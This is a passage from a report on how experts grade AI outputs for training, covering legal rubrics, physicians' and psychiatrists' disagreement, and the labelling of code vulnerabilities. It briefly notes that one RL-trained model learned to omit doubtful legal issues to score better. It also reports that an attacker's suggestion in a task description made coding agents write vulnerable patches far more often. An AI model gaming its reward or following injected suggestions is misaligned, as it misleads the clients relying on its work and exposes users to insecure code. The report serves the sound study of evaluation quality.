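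The results from automated graders are more worrying for training, where a model usually applies the rubric. When GPT-5.4 used the same rubrics, the correlation was −0.250, slightly worse than guessing. From the intermediate to the excellent level, average points for good content rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but average penalties rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the average total fell from 7.5 to 7.3. Ignoring the penalties improved GPT-5.4's ordering considerably but hardly changed the lawyers'.

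### How much of the advantage was length

The case for comparisons is weaker than those correlations suggest, because the response intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Length clearly influenced the lawyers, but they weren't simply picking the longer response, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To measure this, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons they had already made. The excellent response stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to make it the longer of the two. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

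A simple model splits the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. It assumes that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 percentage points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the share not due to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

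According to the model, the excellent response would win 57% of the time if the two were equally long, which is close to the 54.2% for the rubric scores. Much of the gap between the methods could therefore disappear once length is equal. However, the two figures come from different sets of judgements. Rubrics may also favour long responses, and nobody repeated the length test with them.

Some of the preference for length may be justified, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions. But the timing suggests that lawyers skimmed. A comparison typically took 1.92 minutes, enough to read 480 words at 250 words a minute, and in more than half of the comparisons the longer response exceeded the shorter by more than 480 words. The lawyers saw each response twice in a set of three comparisons, which saved some reading, but even the whole set would typically take under six minutes. In the earlier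 study of research reports, ranking three reports took at least 45 minutes.

The intended order may also have been wrong. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience agreed with it in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more agreed in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the gap may be due to chance, or senior lawyers may prefer shorter memos or see problems that juniors miss. A senior lawyer reviewed the method beforehand and found the differences realistic. But the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real draft may be thorough but imprecise.

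JudgmentBench undermines the assumption that a rubric gives better feedback because it costs more and records reasons, though it doesn't show that developers should go back to comparisons. The reasons have to separate better work from worse, and these rubrics, which experts wrote and reviewed, mostly failed to do that for the differences tested.

In training, a machine does the scoring, so the 4.73 minutes matter less than the hours spent writing the rubric. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model, so they can't say which signal would produce one that does better legal work. Foody reports a large improvement in corporate law from training on rubric-graded tasks, which suggests that some legal rubrics work.

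### Rubrics from court judgments

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) got lawyers to agree far more closely in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Their dataset, LEGIT, tests whether a model can predict how a Korean court will decide a case. The rubric comes from the court's own judgment, which a language model breaks down into a tree of issues.

In one case, a dead man's family sues his insurer. The top question in the issue tree is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the contract covers the death, which depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. The judgment records what each side argued on every issue and what the court decided. A grader marks whether the model raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion.

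Two groups of Korean lawyers graded answers to the same 44 problems. The table compares their agreement with agreement in the other rubric projects. A score of 1 means perfect agreement on every measure, but the studies used different statistics, so small differences mean little.

| Rubrics | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers' rubric scores | 0.442 |
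| Akyürek and colleagues | Two experts' verdicts on whether answers met each criterion | 0.589 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two groups of lawyers' scores | 0.87 |

The PRBench rubrics show that agreeing on criteria is easier than agreeing on whether an answer meets them. Experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, weighted from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as sound, yet two experts grading the same answers agreed only moderately. Language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts did with each other.

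LEGIT probably does better because its criteria cover a specific argument and the court's answer to it. "The death was not an external accident" leaves less to interpret than "the memo considers the main risks". It also helps that Lee and colleagues kept only cases in which the law determines the order, and left out those where the judge has discretion, such as over the length of a prison sentence. They could also use the court's decision as an answer key, because a model that predicts a ruling should match it, which isn't true of a model that argues for one side. The 0.87 may make the rubrics look somewhat better than they are, since half of the total score depends on the final order, which is easy to check.

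Even close agreement doesn't guarantee that a rubric trains the right behaviour. Lee and colleagues used the scores to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with RL. It got more issues and final orders right, but raised fewer of the issues the court had considered. The scoring helps explain why. The final order is worth 5 points out of 10, raising the issues is worth 2 and deciding them correctly is worth 3. In a case with five issues below the top one, a model earns 0.4 points for raising an issue it then gets wrong. If raising the issue increases the chance of a wrong final order by more than 8 percentage points, the model scores better by leaving it out, even though a client would usually want to hear about a doubtful issue.

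The rubrics also leave out one of the five checks, whether the model cites the right authority. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases that stood for the same rule, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. A grader that accepted only the court's own citations would mark good answers wrong. Checking whether any other citation was real and relevant would have required access to judgments that Korea doesn't freely publish.

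### Testing whether a rubric can separate answers

In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put more expert work into each rubric. Three legal experts annotated every question independently, and the team combined their criteria into one rubric. The experts had first agreed on standards for common problems, such as what an answer should do when the law varies by place or the user has left out a fact. Annotating the 872 questions on Chinese law cost about $154,000, or roughly $177 per question.

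One question concerns a car that secures three debts. The owner mortgaged it to B, who registered the mortgage, and later pledged it to C. The repair shop, D, is keeping it until someone pays the bill. The rubric gives 10 points for the right order of payment, which is D, then B, then C. It gives 8 points for explaining why D comes first, 8 for explaining why B comes before C, and separate points for citing the relevant articles of the Civil Code. The sample answer earned 26 points for its reasoning and conclusion and none for citations, so a developer can see what it lacked.

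Chen and colleagues then tested each rubric on answers from small, medium and large versions of the Qwen3 model. If the scores didn't rise with the model's size, or hardly differed, they looked for vague or overly broad criteria. An AI tool suggested repairs, and legal experts reviewed them. The team dropped questions that still couldn't separate the answers. The final set has 649 of the original 872 questions.

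The JudgmentBench rubrics would probably have failed this kind of test. It is also easier than JudgmentBench's comparisons, because the largest Qwen3 model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas JudgmentBench's responses all came from the same strong model. A rubric can separate a good answer from a bad one and still be useless for choosing between two competent memos, which a developer needs to do to improve a model that is already good. Larger models may also write longer answers, so this test could have the same weakness as the JudgmentBench comparisons.

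The evidence favours criteria that each test one legal point, state the correct conclusion, and distinguish between answers of roughly the quality the current model produces. Lawyers' comparisons of such answers can help check whether the criteria distinguish between them correctly, if the answers are similar in length and the lawyers have time to read them. Citations need to be checked separately against a legal database.

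How much lawyers' time this takes depends on the type of work. For disputes that courts have already decided, judges have done much of the expert work, so Lee and colleagues could build rubrics for 24,406 cases with little help from lawyers. The Ansys memo has no public judgment to draw on, so someone who knows mergers and equity awards has to write down the right answer. If that answer depends on commercial judgment, another lawyer may reasonably disagree.

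## What it takes to judge medical advice

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I've had a headache for three days and ibuprofen has stopped helping. Can I take more?" A clinician grading the answer has to make at least five judgements. The question and the errors below are invented.

| What the clinician judges | A possible error |
|---|---|
| The facts are right | It gives a prescription dose as the limit for tablets bought in a supermarket |
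| The urgency is right | It mentions fever and a stiff neck in the last line, after a paragraph on drinking water |
| It deals with missing information | It never asks how much the person has already taken, or whether they are pregnant |
| The risk is acceptable | It suggests adding aspirin, which makes bleeding more likely |
| No harm appears later | It recommends a daily painkiller, which can itself cause headaches after a few months |

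OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* gives a similar list. The company's physicians look for answers that miss important context, sound too confident, leave the next steps unclear or fail to tell someone to see a doctor. They have reviewed more than 700,000 answers.

The requirements for good medical advice conflict. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of Chinese medical cases built at Alibaba, gives physicians 73 general criteria to draw on when they write rubrics. One criterion is that an answer should start with warning symptoms, and another is that it shouldn't alarm people about minor complaints. The model should ask for missing information, but it shouldn't withhold all the advice it could safely give in the meantime. Most headaches are harmless, so an answer that sends everyone with a headache to hospital is a bad one. The clinician has to decide,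 without knowing who asked, whether an answer strikes the right balance.

Harm that appears later is the hardest to grade because a clinician can't see it in the answer or look up what happened to the patient. Checking a legal citation is easier, since a lawyer can look up the case the same afternoon.

### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, includes physicians' verdicts on models' answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts, in which 186 physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion. About 94% of these pairings had only two graders.

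The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases (1 − 2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was only about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also asked where the variation in verdicts comes from. Their model treats each verdict as the sum of an average, an adjustment for how lenient the physician is, an adjustment for how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. The physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and the remainder for 81.8%.

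They interpret the remainder as noise in physicians' judgement. But the model has no term for how good each answer is, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 62% of it lies within cases. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% as noise.

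| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some answers are better than others | about 22% |
| Physicians disagree about a particular answer | about 60% |

Even with this correction, disagreement over particular answers is the largest source of variation. Unfortunately for developers, the obvious remedies address the smaller sources. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians didn't agree more within their own specialty either, although the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded, which could hide a real effect.

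It is also hard to predict which answers need a second opinion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model that used features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

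When judging an answer to the headache question, one physician may picture a healthy student and another a 70-year-old on blood thinners, so they can reach opposite verdicts even though they agree about the medicine. If the evidence itself is uncertain, by contrast, both physicians probably know this and can agree that the answer should say so.

A developer could therefore reduce disputes by adding a few details to each question, which is much cheaper than hiring more physicians. The benefit would be modest, though, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes. Some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing facts. Physicians disagreed most often (30.0%) on criteria about whether an answer sought more context, compared with 25.8% on emergency referrals and 19.2% on expressing uncertainty. Real patients also leave things out, and training a model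 only on complete questions would not teach it to request missing details.

No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging grades from more physicians would reduce this kind of random inconsistency, but it would not remove differences in their standards.

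### Forty-two psychiatrists for one rating

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, looked directly for differences in experts' standards. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. They then worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

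The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how many raters it would take to make up for this. Set the total variation in one person's ratings to 1, of which r is real and 1 − r is noise. Averaging k raters leaves the real part unchanged and, if their errors are independent, divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the real part divided by the new total:

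R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.8, a common target, this simplifies to k = 4(1 − r) / r.

| Quality rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
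| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |

The three-rater figures come from the study, and the formula reproduces them to within 0.001. Having 42 psychiatrists rate all 360 answers would take 15,120 readings, compared with 1,080 for three. The same formula suggests that HealthBench, with agreement of about 0.37, would need seven physicians per case instead of the usual two. Disagreement can therefore create a shortage of experts even where there seem to be plenty, because each reliable label requires several of them.

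Despite the low ICC, the psychiatrists' ratings were on average only about half a point from the group's mean. ICC also falls when the answers being rated are similar, because there is less real variation to detect, and chatbots often give similar answers to people in distress. The same three psychiatrists would probably have had a higher ICC on a set that included some terrible answers.

The subjects on which they differed most are still worrying, because the least reliable labels are for some of the answers where a mistake could be fatal. Their ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

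### What an average of two standards teaches

Jafari and colleagues think that averaging ratings would fail even if a developer could afford 42 psychiatrists, because the three they studied disagreed in consistent ways. The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, or how clearly an answer stated the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this quality. Of the 170 answers that Psychiatrist A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

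In interviews, the experts explained the difference. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. These standards reflected their broader approaches. A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, while C was concerned with cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not come back.

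Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist chose and which may not even be a fair compromise. Suppose A gives an answer a 4 with or without the reminder, while C gives it a 2 without the reminder and a 5 with it. Adding the reminder then raises the average from 3 to 4.5. A reward model trained on these averages would learn C's rule because A had no strong view about the reminder. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a system makes, even though no one decided that it should.

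They doubt that more discussion would help, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible way of practising. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start, that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate, and that strong disagreement trigger human review.

The disagreement over boundaries may have a simpler fix, because it was largely about whether an answer has to say that it comes from an AI. Raters would agree almost perfectly on a yes-or-no criterion for whether an answer says so. The developer would then have to decide how many points the criterion was worth, which is a policy decision that doesn't require 42 psychiatrists. Empathy, on which A and C differed by an average of 1.2 points, would be harder to split into a yes-or-no criterion and a policy decision. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't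 separate clinical philosophy from personal habit.

The HealthBench results support using narrower questions. Differences in raters' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in its yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the psychiatrists' average scores across all eight qualities ranged from 3.64 to 4.19 on a five-point scale, where each rater had to decide what a 3 meant.

### Criteria written for one case

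ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians, 135 in all, grade the same 11 models' answers to 250 cases. This gave them 82,500 pairs of verdicts to compare.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations with patients, along with their criteria, for Japan. A language model drafted the changes, one physician revised them, and two others reviewed the result while grading a model's answer.

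The table compares physicians' agreement in the three projects. Macro-F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met". A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the verdicts are evenly split. The approximate figures follow from the published rates.

| | Matching verdicts | Macro-F1 | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 77.5% | 0.57 to 0.73, by theme | about 0.37 |
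| ClinConsensus | about 77% | 0.71 to 0.84, by model | about 0.54 |
| JHealthBench-L | 75.6% | 0.756 | 0.51 |

Physicians gave matching verdicts about equally often in all three projects. But HealthBench physicians said yes 77% of the time, which means many of their matches could be due to chance, while ClinConsensus physicians said yes about half the time. After correction for chance, agreement was clearly better in the Chinese and Japanese projects, though still far from perfect.

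Graders most likely agreed more closely on ClinConsensus than on HealthBench because its criteria are more specific. About 42% of them apply to a single case, and many name a drug, a dose or a test result. The HealthBench verdicts were on criteria general enough to apply to many conversations. Lawyers agreed more closely on the Korean court rubrics for much the same reason. However, ClinConsensus also had people checking the graders' work, which would remove careless mistakes, and its builders left out cases that models already handled well.

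Physicians in ClinConsensus agreed least on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The difficult cases were often plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to call an ambulance, who shouldn't take a drug, or what follow-up the patient needed. So even with narrow criteria, physicians struggle to agree about urgency, risk and later harm.

Writing such criteria takes a lot of physicians' time. Each ClinConsensus case took 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review. JHealthBench-L took about an hour per case because it started from existing rubrics and machine drafts. Its reviewers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a criterion needed changing, but only 75.6% on whether an answer met it. The legal experts who built PRBench had the same experience.

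The Japanese project also shows that medical criteria, like legal ones, depend on the country. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.51 under the original criteria, translated but not adapted, which required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised the answer for not telling the user to take aspirin. It scored 0.84 under the adapted criteria.

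Translation had little effect on how the 18 models ranked, so a developer comparing models might never notice the problem. The problem would matter much more in training, because RL rewards individual answers, and the translated rubric would reward a model for giving people in Japan a Brazilian phone number.

Hisada and colleagues also found plain mistakes in HealthBench, and a physician who faithfully follows a mistaken rubric still produces bad feedback. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medicine, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria that nobody reconciled.

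### When the model outscores the doctor

All of this assumes that physicians know better than the model. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the test's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0.

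The result calls for caution because OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. But the choice of tasks should have favoured the doctors, if anyone. About a third came from physicians looking for models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included a disproportionate number of the hardest conversations. Answer length can't fully explain the result either, because the scoring adjusts for it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the same trend in earlier results from the original HealthBench. Doctors could still improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring doctors who worked without AI. OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions.

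That objection has some force, because a rubric score measures how much of a list an answer covers, and a doctor answering a question leaves out much that the same doctor would put on a checklist. Physicians wrote the ClinConsensus criteria, spending a working day or more on each case and having colleagues review the result. When physicians wrote answers to 285 ClinConsensus cases, other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. Models' answers met between 40% and 52%, even though the automated grader that marked them was stricter than the physician graders.

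A doctor's grade can remain useful after the model's answers have become better than the doctor's, partly because checking whether an answer mentions a stiff neck is easier than remembering to mention it. But machines can do that kind of checking too. In ClinConsensus, a small model trained on physicians' verdicts matched the two groups of physicians at 0.844 and 0.808, slightly better than the groups matched each other. The ability to say what belongs on the checklist is still scarce.

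Doctors did better in *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from real consultations. It used 5,620 cases from JD Health, a Chinese online hospital, including the photographs and test reports patients had uploaded. On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7. Doctors with ample time and reference materials scored 60.1.

The scoring may have helped the doctors somewhat, because a language model drafted each rubric with access to the original doctor's reply, and the rubrics included length limits. Physicians did revise the drafts, however. Developers have also released much stronger models since, so the doctors' lead of more than nine points may be gone.

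Across the full set, the best models met more of the desirable criteria than the original doctors did, but they also received more penalties for faults such as unsafe or unsupported advice. The largest gap was in taking a patient's history, where doctors scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. The models tended to answer when the doctors asked for missing information. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 more recent models, suggests that some unevenness remains. On HealthBench Professional, its ten highest-ranked models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions.

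A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful, but a developer has to use the doctor's grades differently. Suppose the model is right about 90% of yes-or-no clinical questions and the doctor about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model will be right on 13.5% of questions (0.9 × 0.15), and only the doctor on 8.5% (0.1 × 0.85). They will therefore disagree on 22% of questions, and the doctor's corrections will be wrong in 61% of those cases, so training on them would make the model worse.

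Yet those disagreements contain 85% of the model's errors. A panel of doctors with time and reference books could catch most of these errors by reviewing only the disputed 22%. The first doctor's grade would then be used to flag answers for review rather than as the correct answer. This would work less well if doctors and models made the same mistakes, which is likely where they have learned from the same guidelines.

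The calculation also assumes that the doctor and the model are given the same text. A clinician who examines the patient, or who phones a month later, has information the model lacks. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." For the headache question, a phone call would at least show whether the person was now taking ibuprofen every day.

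## What it takes to judge whether code is secure

Suppose a company asks a model for a function that updates an employee's remaining leave when they book time off. The model writes this:

```python
def book_leave(days_left, days_requested):
    if days_requested > days_left:
        raise ValueError("Not enough leave")
    return days_left - days_requested
```

The tests start with 20 days of leave and check that booking 5 days leaves 15, booking 20 leaves none, and the function rejects a request for 21. The function passes, but an employee can request −5 days and increase their leave to 25 days.

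One call to the function is enough to prove that this flaw exists, and a program can repeat the call and check the result. It is much harder to prove that the function is secure, because you have to show that no input lets anyone do something they shouldn't. If both numbers are 32-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Even then, the tests wouldn't show whether an employee can book leave from a colleague's balance, because that depends on code elsewhere.

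Unlike tests, formal verification software can sometimes prove mathematically that a small function follows a given rule for every possible input, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. But somebody has to supply the rules, and the proof doesn't cover any they forget.

Code that works can still be insecure. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches that coding agents wrote contained a vulnerability. The share rose to 40.7% when an attacker had added a suggestion to the description of the problem. A developer who rewards a model only for passing tests would reward the vulnerable patches as much as the secure ones.

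### How often reviewers miss a flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how well people spot this kind of mistake. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. 80 of the reviewers saw code that allowed SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text typed by a user can become part of a database command. The other 66 saw code that accepted a negative number without checking it, much like the leave function. The researchers didn't mention security at first. They then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

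| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Even after the warning, 41% of the reviewers missed the flaw in the code they were given. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

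Years of professional experience made no significant difference to how well reviewers found vulnerabilities. The reviewers who did better reviewed code often and habitually thought about vulnerabilities while programming. A developer looking for security feedback therefore can't assume that an experienced programmer is an expert. But in the experiment reported in *Less is More* (2022), reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. An AI critic that pointed to suspicious lines might help more than a general instruction.

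Some security judgments also depend on facts outside the code. One participant in that experiment noted that writing password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) to a log might or might not be a vulnerability, depending on who can read the log and who can read the database.

Panels of reviewers are more useful for code because a flaw is easier to prove than security. One reviewer who can demonstrate a flaw settles the matter, whereas a panel judging a legal memo has to vote. If each reviewer independently has a 21% chance of finding the unchecked number, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 13 reviewers finds it. A majority of the 13 would find it only about 1% of the time. In practice reviewers share blind spots, so reaching 95% would take more than 13. The reviewer who finds the flaw also has to demonstrate it, since otherwise somebody has to investigate every false alarm.

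### Where labels come from

Training a model to find or avoid vulnerabilities takes many pieces of code labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". Developers have five main sources of labels, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A program searches the code for risky patterns without running it | Raises false alarms and misses patterns it has no rule for |
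| Past fixes | Every function changed by a security fix counts as vulnerable | Fixes also change harmless functions |
| Planted flaws | A person or a model adds a known flaw to existing code | The flaws may not resemble real ones |
| Expert review | Security specialists read the code | Is slow, and specialists miss things |
| Running the code | Someone builds an input that triggers the flaw | Inputs are hard to build, and failing to find one proves little |

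Large datasets of real code usually take their vulnerability labels from past fixes, and many of those labels are wrong. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, cite an audit that found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in the datasets it examined were inaccurate. A second audit checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

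The result for Devign is surprising because experts labelled the data. According to Nong and colleagues, four professional security researchers spent 600 hours labelling it in two rounds and checking each other's work. A possible explanation is that a team can correctly recognise a security fix but misidentify the function that caused the problem. Zhang and Chen point out that these are different tasks.

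Expert checking also takes a lot of work because so many candidates fail. PatchDB, a collection of security fixes, used a search to find promising candidates, which people then checked by hand. Only 25% were security fixes, so each usable example took four checks on average. Artificially generated variants then added more data.

Reading a single function is rarely enough to judge whether it is secure. Researchers who audited BigVul and DiverseVul concluded that none of the functions they considered vulnerable could be judged from its own code alone. The leave function can't be either, because another part of the program might already reject negative numbers. An expert may therefore have to understand a large program to label a few lines of it.

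Running the code gives much stronger evidence. Nong and colleagues found that 23 of 24 datasets of tests and exploits had independently checked labels, compared with 14 of 36 datasets of code samples. But few flaws come with a working demonstration. One benchmark started with 448 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and ended up with 23 that could be triggered and tested automatically.

### Experts who write the rule for each case

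Experts can make static analysis more reliable by tailoring it to one flaw at a time. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a test in which models fill in missing code in real web projects. Ten graduate students with experience of finding and fixing vulnerabilities built the test. Automatic filters cut more than 100,000 records of known vulnerabilities to 199 candidates. The students checked these by hand, kept 40, and wrote rules for each that trace how untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. They then made 80 variants by renaming and rearranging the code.

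None of the 26 models tested in 2025 scored as much as 50 out of 100 on security, although two scored above 90 on whether their code fitted into the project and passed basic checks. Those models are now old, but the way the students chose their cases is a more lasting limitation. The set covers four common types of web vulnerability, and one filter kept only flaws that existing analysers had detected, so the set leaves out flaws that analysers can't detect.

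### Agents that check labels by running code

Most of the work in building a demonstration is routine, so Zhang and Chen gave it to AI agents. For each function labelled vulnerable, an agent running Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilds the program as it was before and after the fix. It works out what might be wrong, writes an input to trigger the flaw, and runs both versions on it. The agents checked all 35,849 vulnerable labels in three datasets, using about 20 minutes of agent time per label, at a total cost of $60,000, or $1.67 per label.

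| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label changed to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable result | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

A fix to the compression library zstd shows how the wrong labels arose. The fix changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, even though the fix only added debugging messages to three of them. The agent got the fourth function to write outside its allotted memory, showed that the fixed version didn't, and corrected the labels of the other three.

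PrimeVul did much better because its builders used stricter rules to decide which changed functions count as vulnerable. Past fixes can evidently be a good source of examples without an expert reading every function, although strict rules leave fewer to use.

The agents needed far more evidence to clear a function of a suspected flaw than to confirm the flaw. To change a label to "not vulnerable", an agent had to meet seven conditions, including evidence that the disputed lines had run and that its tools could have detected the flaw. It also had to explain from the code why the function wasn't vulnerable. If it couldn't, the label stayed undecided, which happened with more than a fifth of the labels. A label corrected to "not vulnerable" rules out only the suspected flaw, so the function could still have others.

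Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 581 labels, only 1.6% of the total, without knowing what the agent had decided. They agreed with 90% to 92% of its confirmations and 93% to 99% of its corrections, depending on the dataset, but both had helped define the criteria. Agreement was weaker with two earlier human audits of BigVul, at 0.55 and 0.36 after correcting for chance. The two audits agreed with each other at 0.55, so the agent matched one of them about as well as they matched each other.

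When researchers plant a flaw in code, they know which function contains it. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) uses AI agents to add a chosen type of weakness to sound code, check the result and correct their own mistakes. Between 91% and 95% of the attempts produced the intended flaw. The team checked small functions with formal verification software, and experienced security researchers checked larger ones by hand. Adding these examples to the training data improved the average score of vulnerability detectors by about 22%. But the system supports only 133 types of weakness, and the code around a planted flaw may contain real flaws that nobody has labelled.

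### What automatic rewards can replace

Some security questions don't require an expert. Models sometimes write code that loads a software package that doesn't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker could publish a harmful package under that name. A search of a public registry shows whether a package exists. Nong and colleagues describe a study that ran this check on 576,000 code samples and found 205,474 different invented names. A developer could use the same check as a training reward, much as a legal database can be used to catch invented cases.

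Most vulnerabilities lack such a simple check. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward for Python programs that combines tests with a static analyser. A program that passes its tests still loses points if the analyser reports serious security warnings. Models seldom passed every test, so the reward gave them little to learn from.

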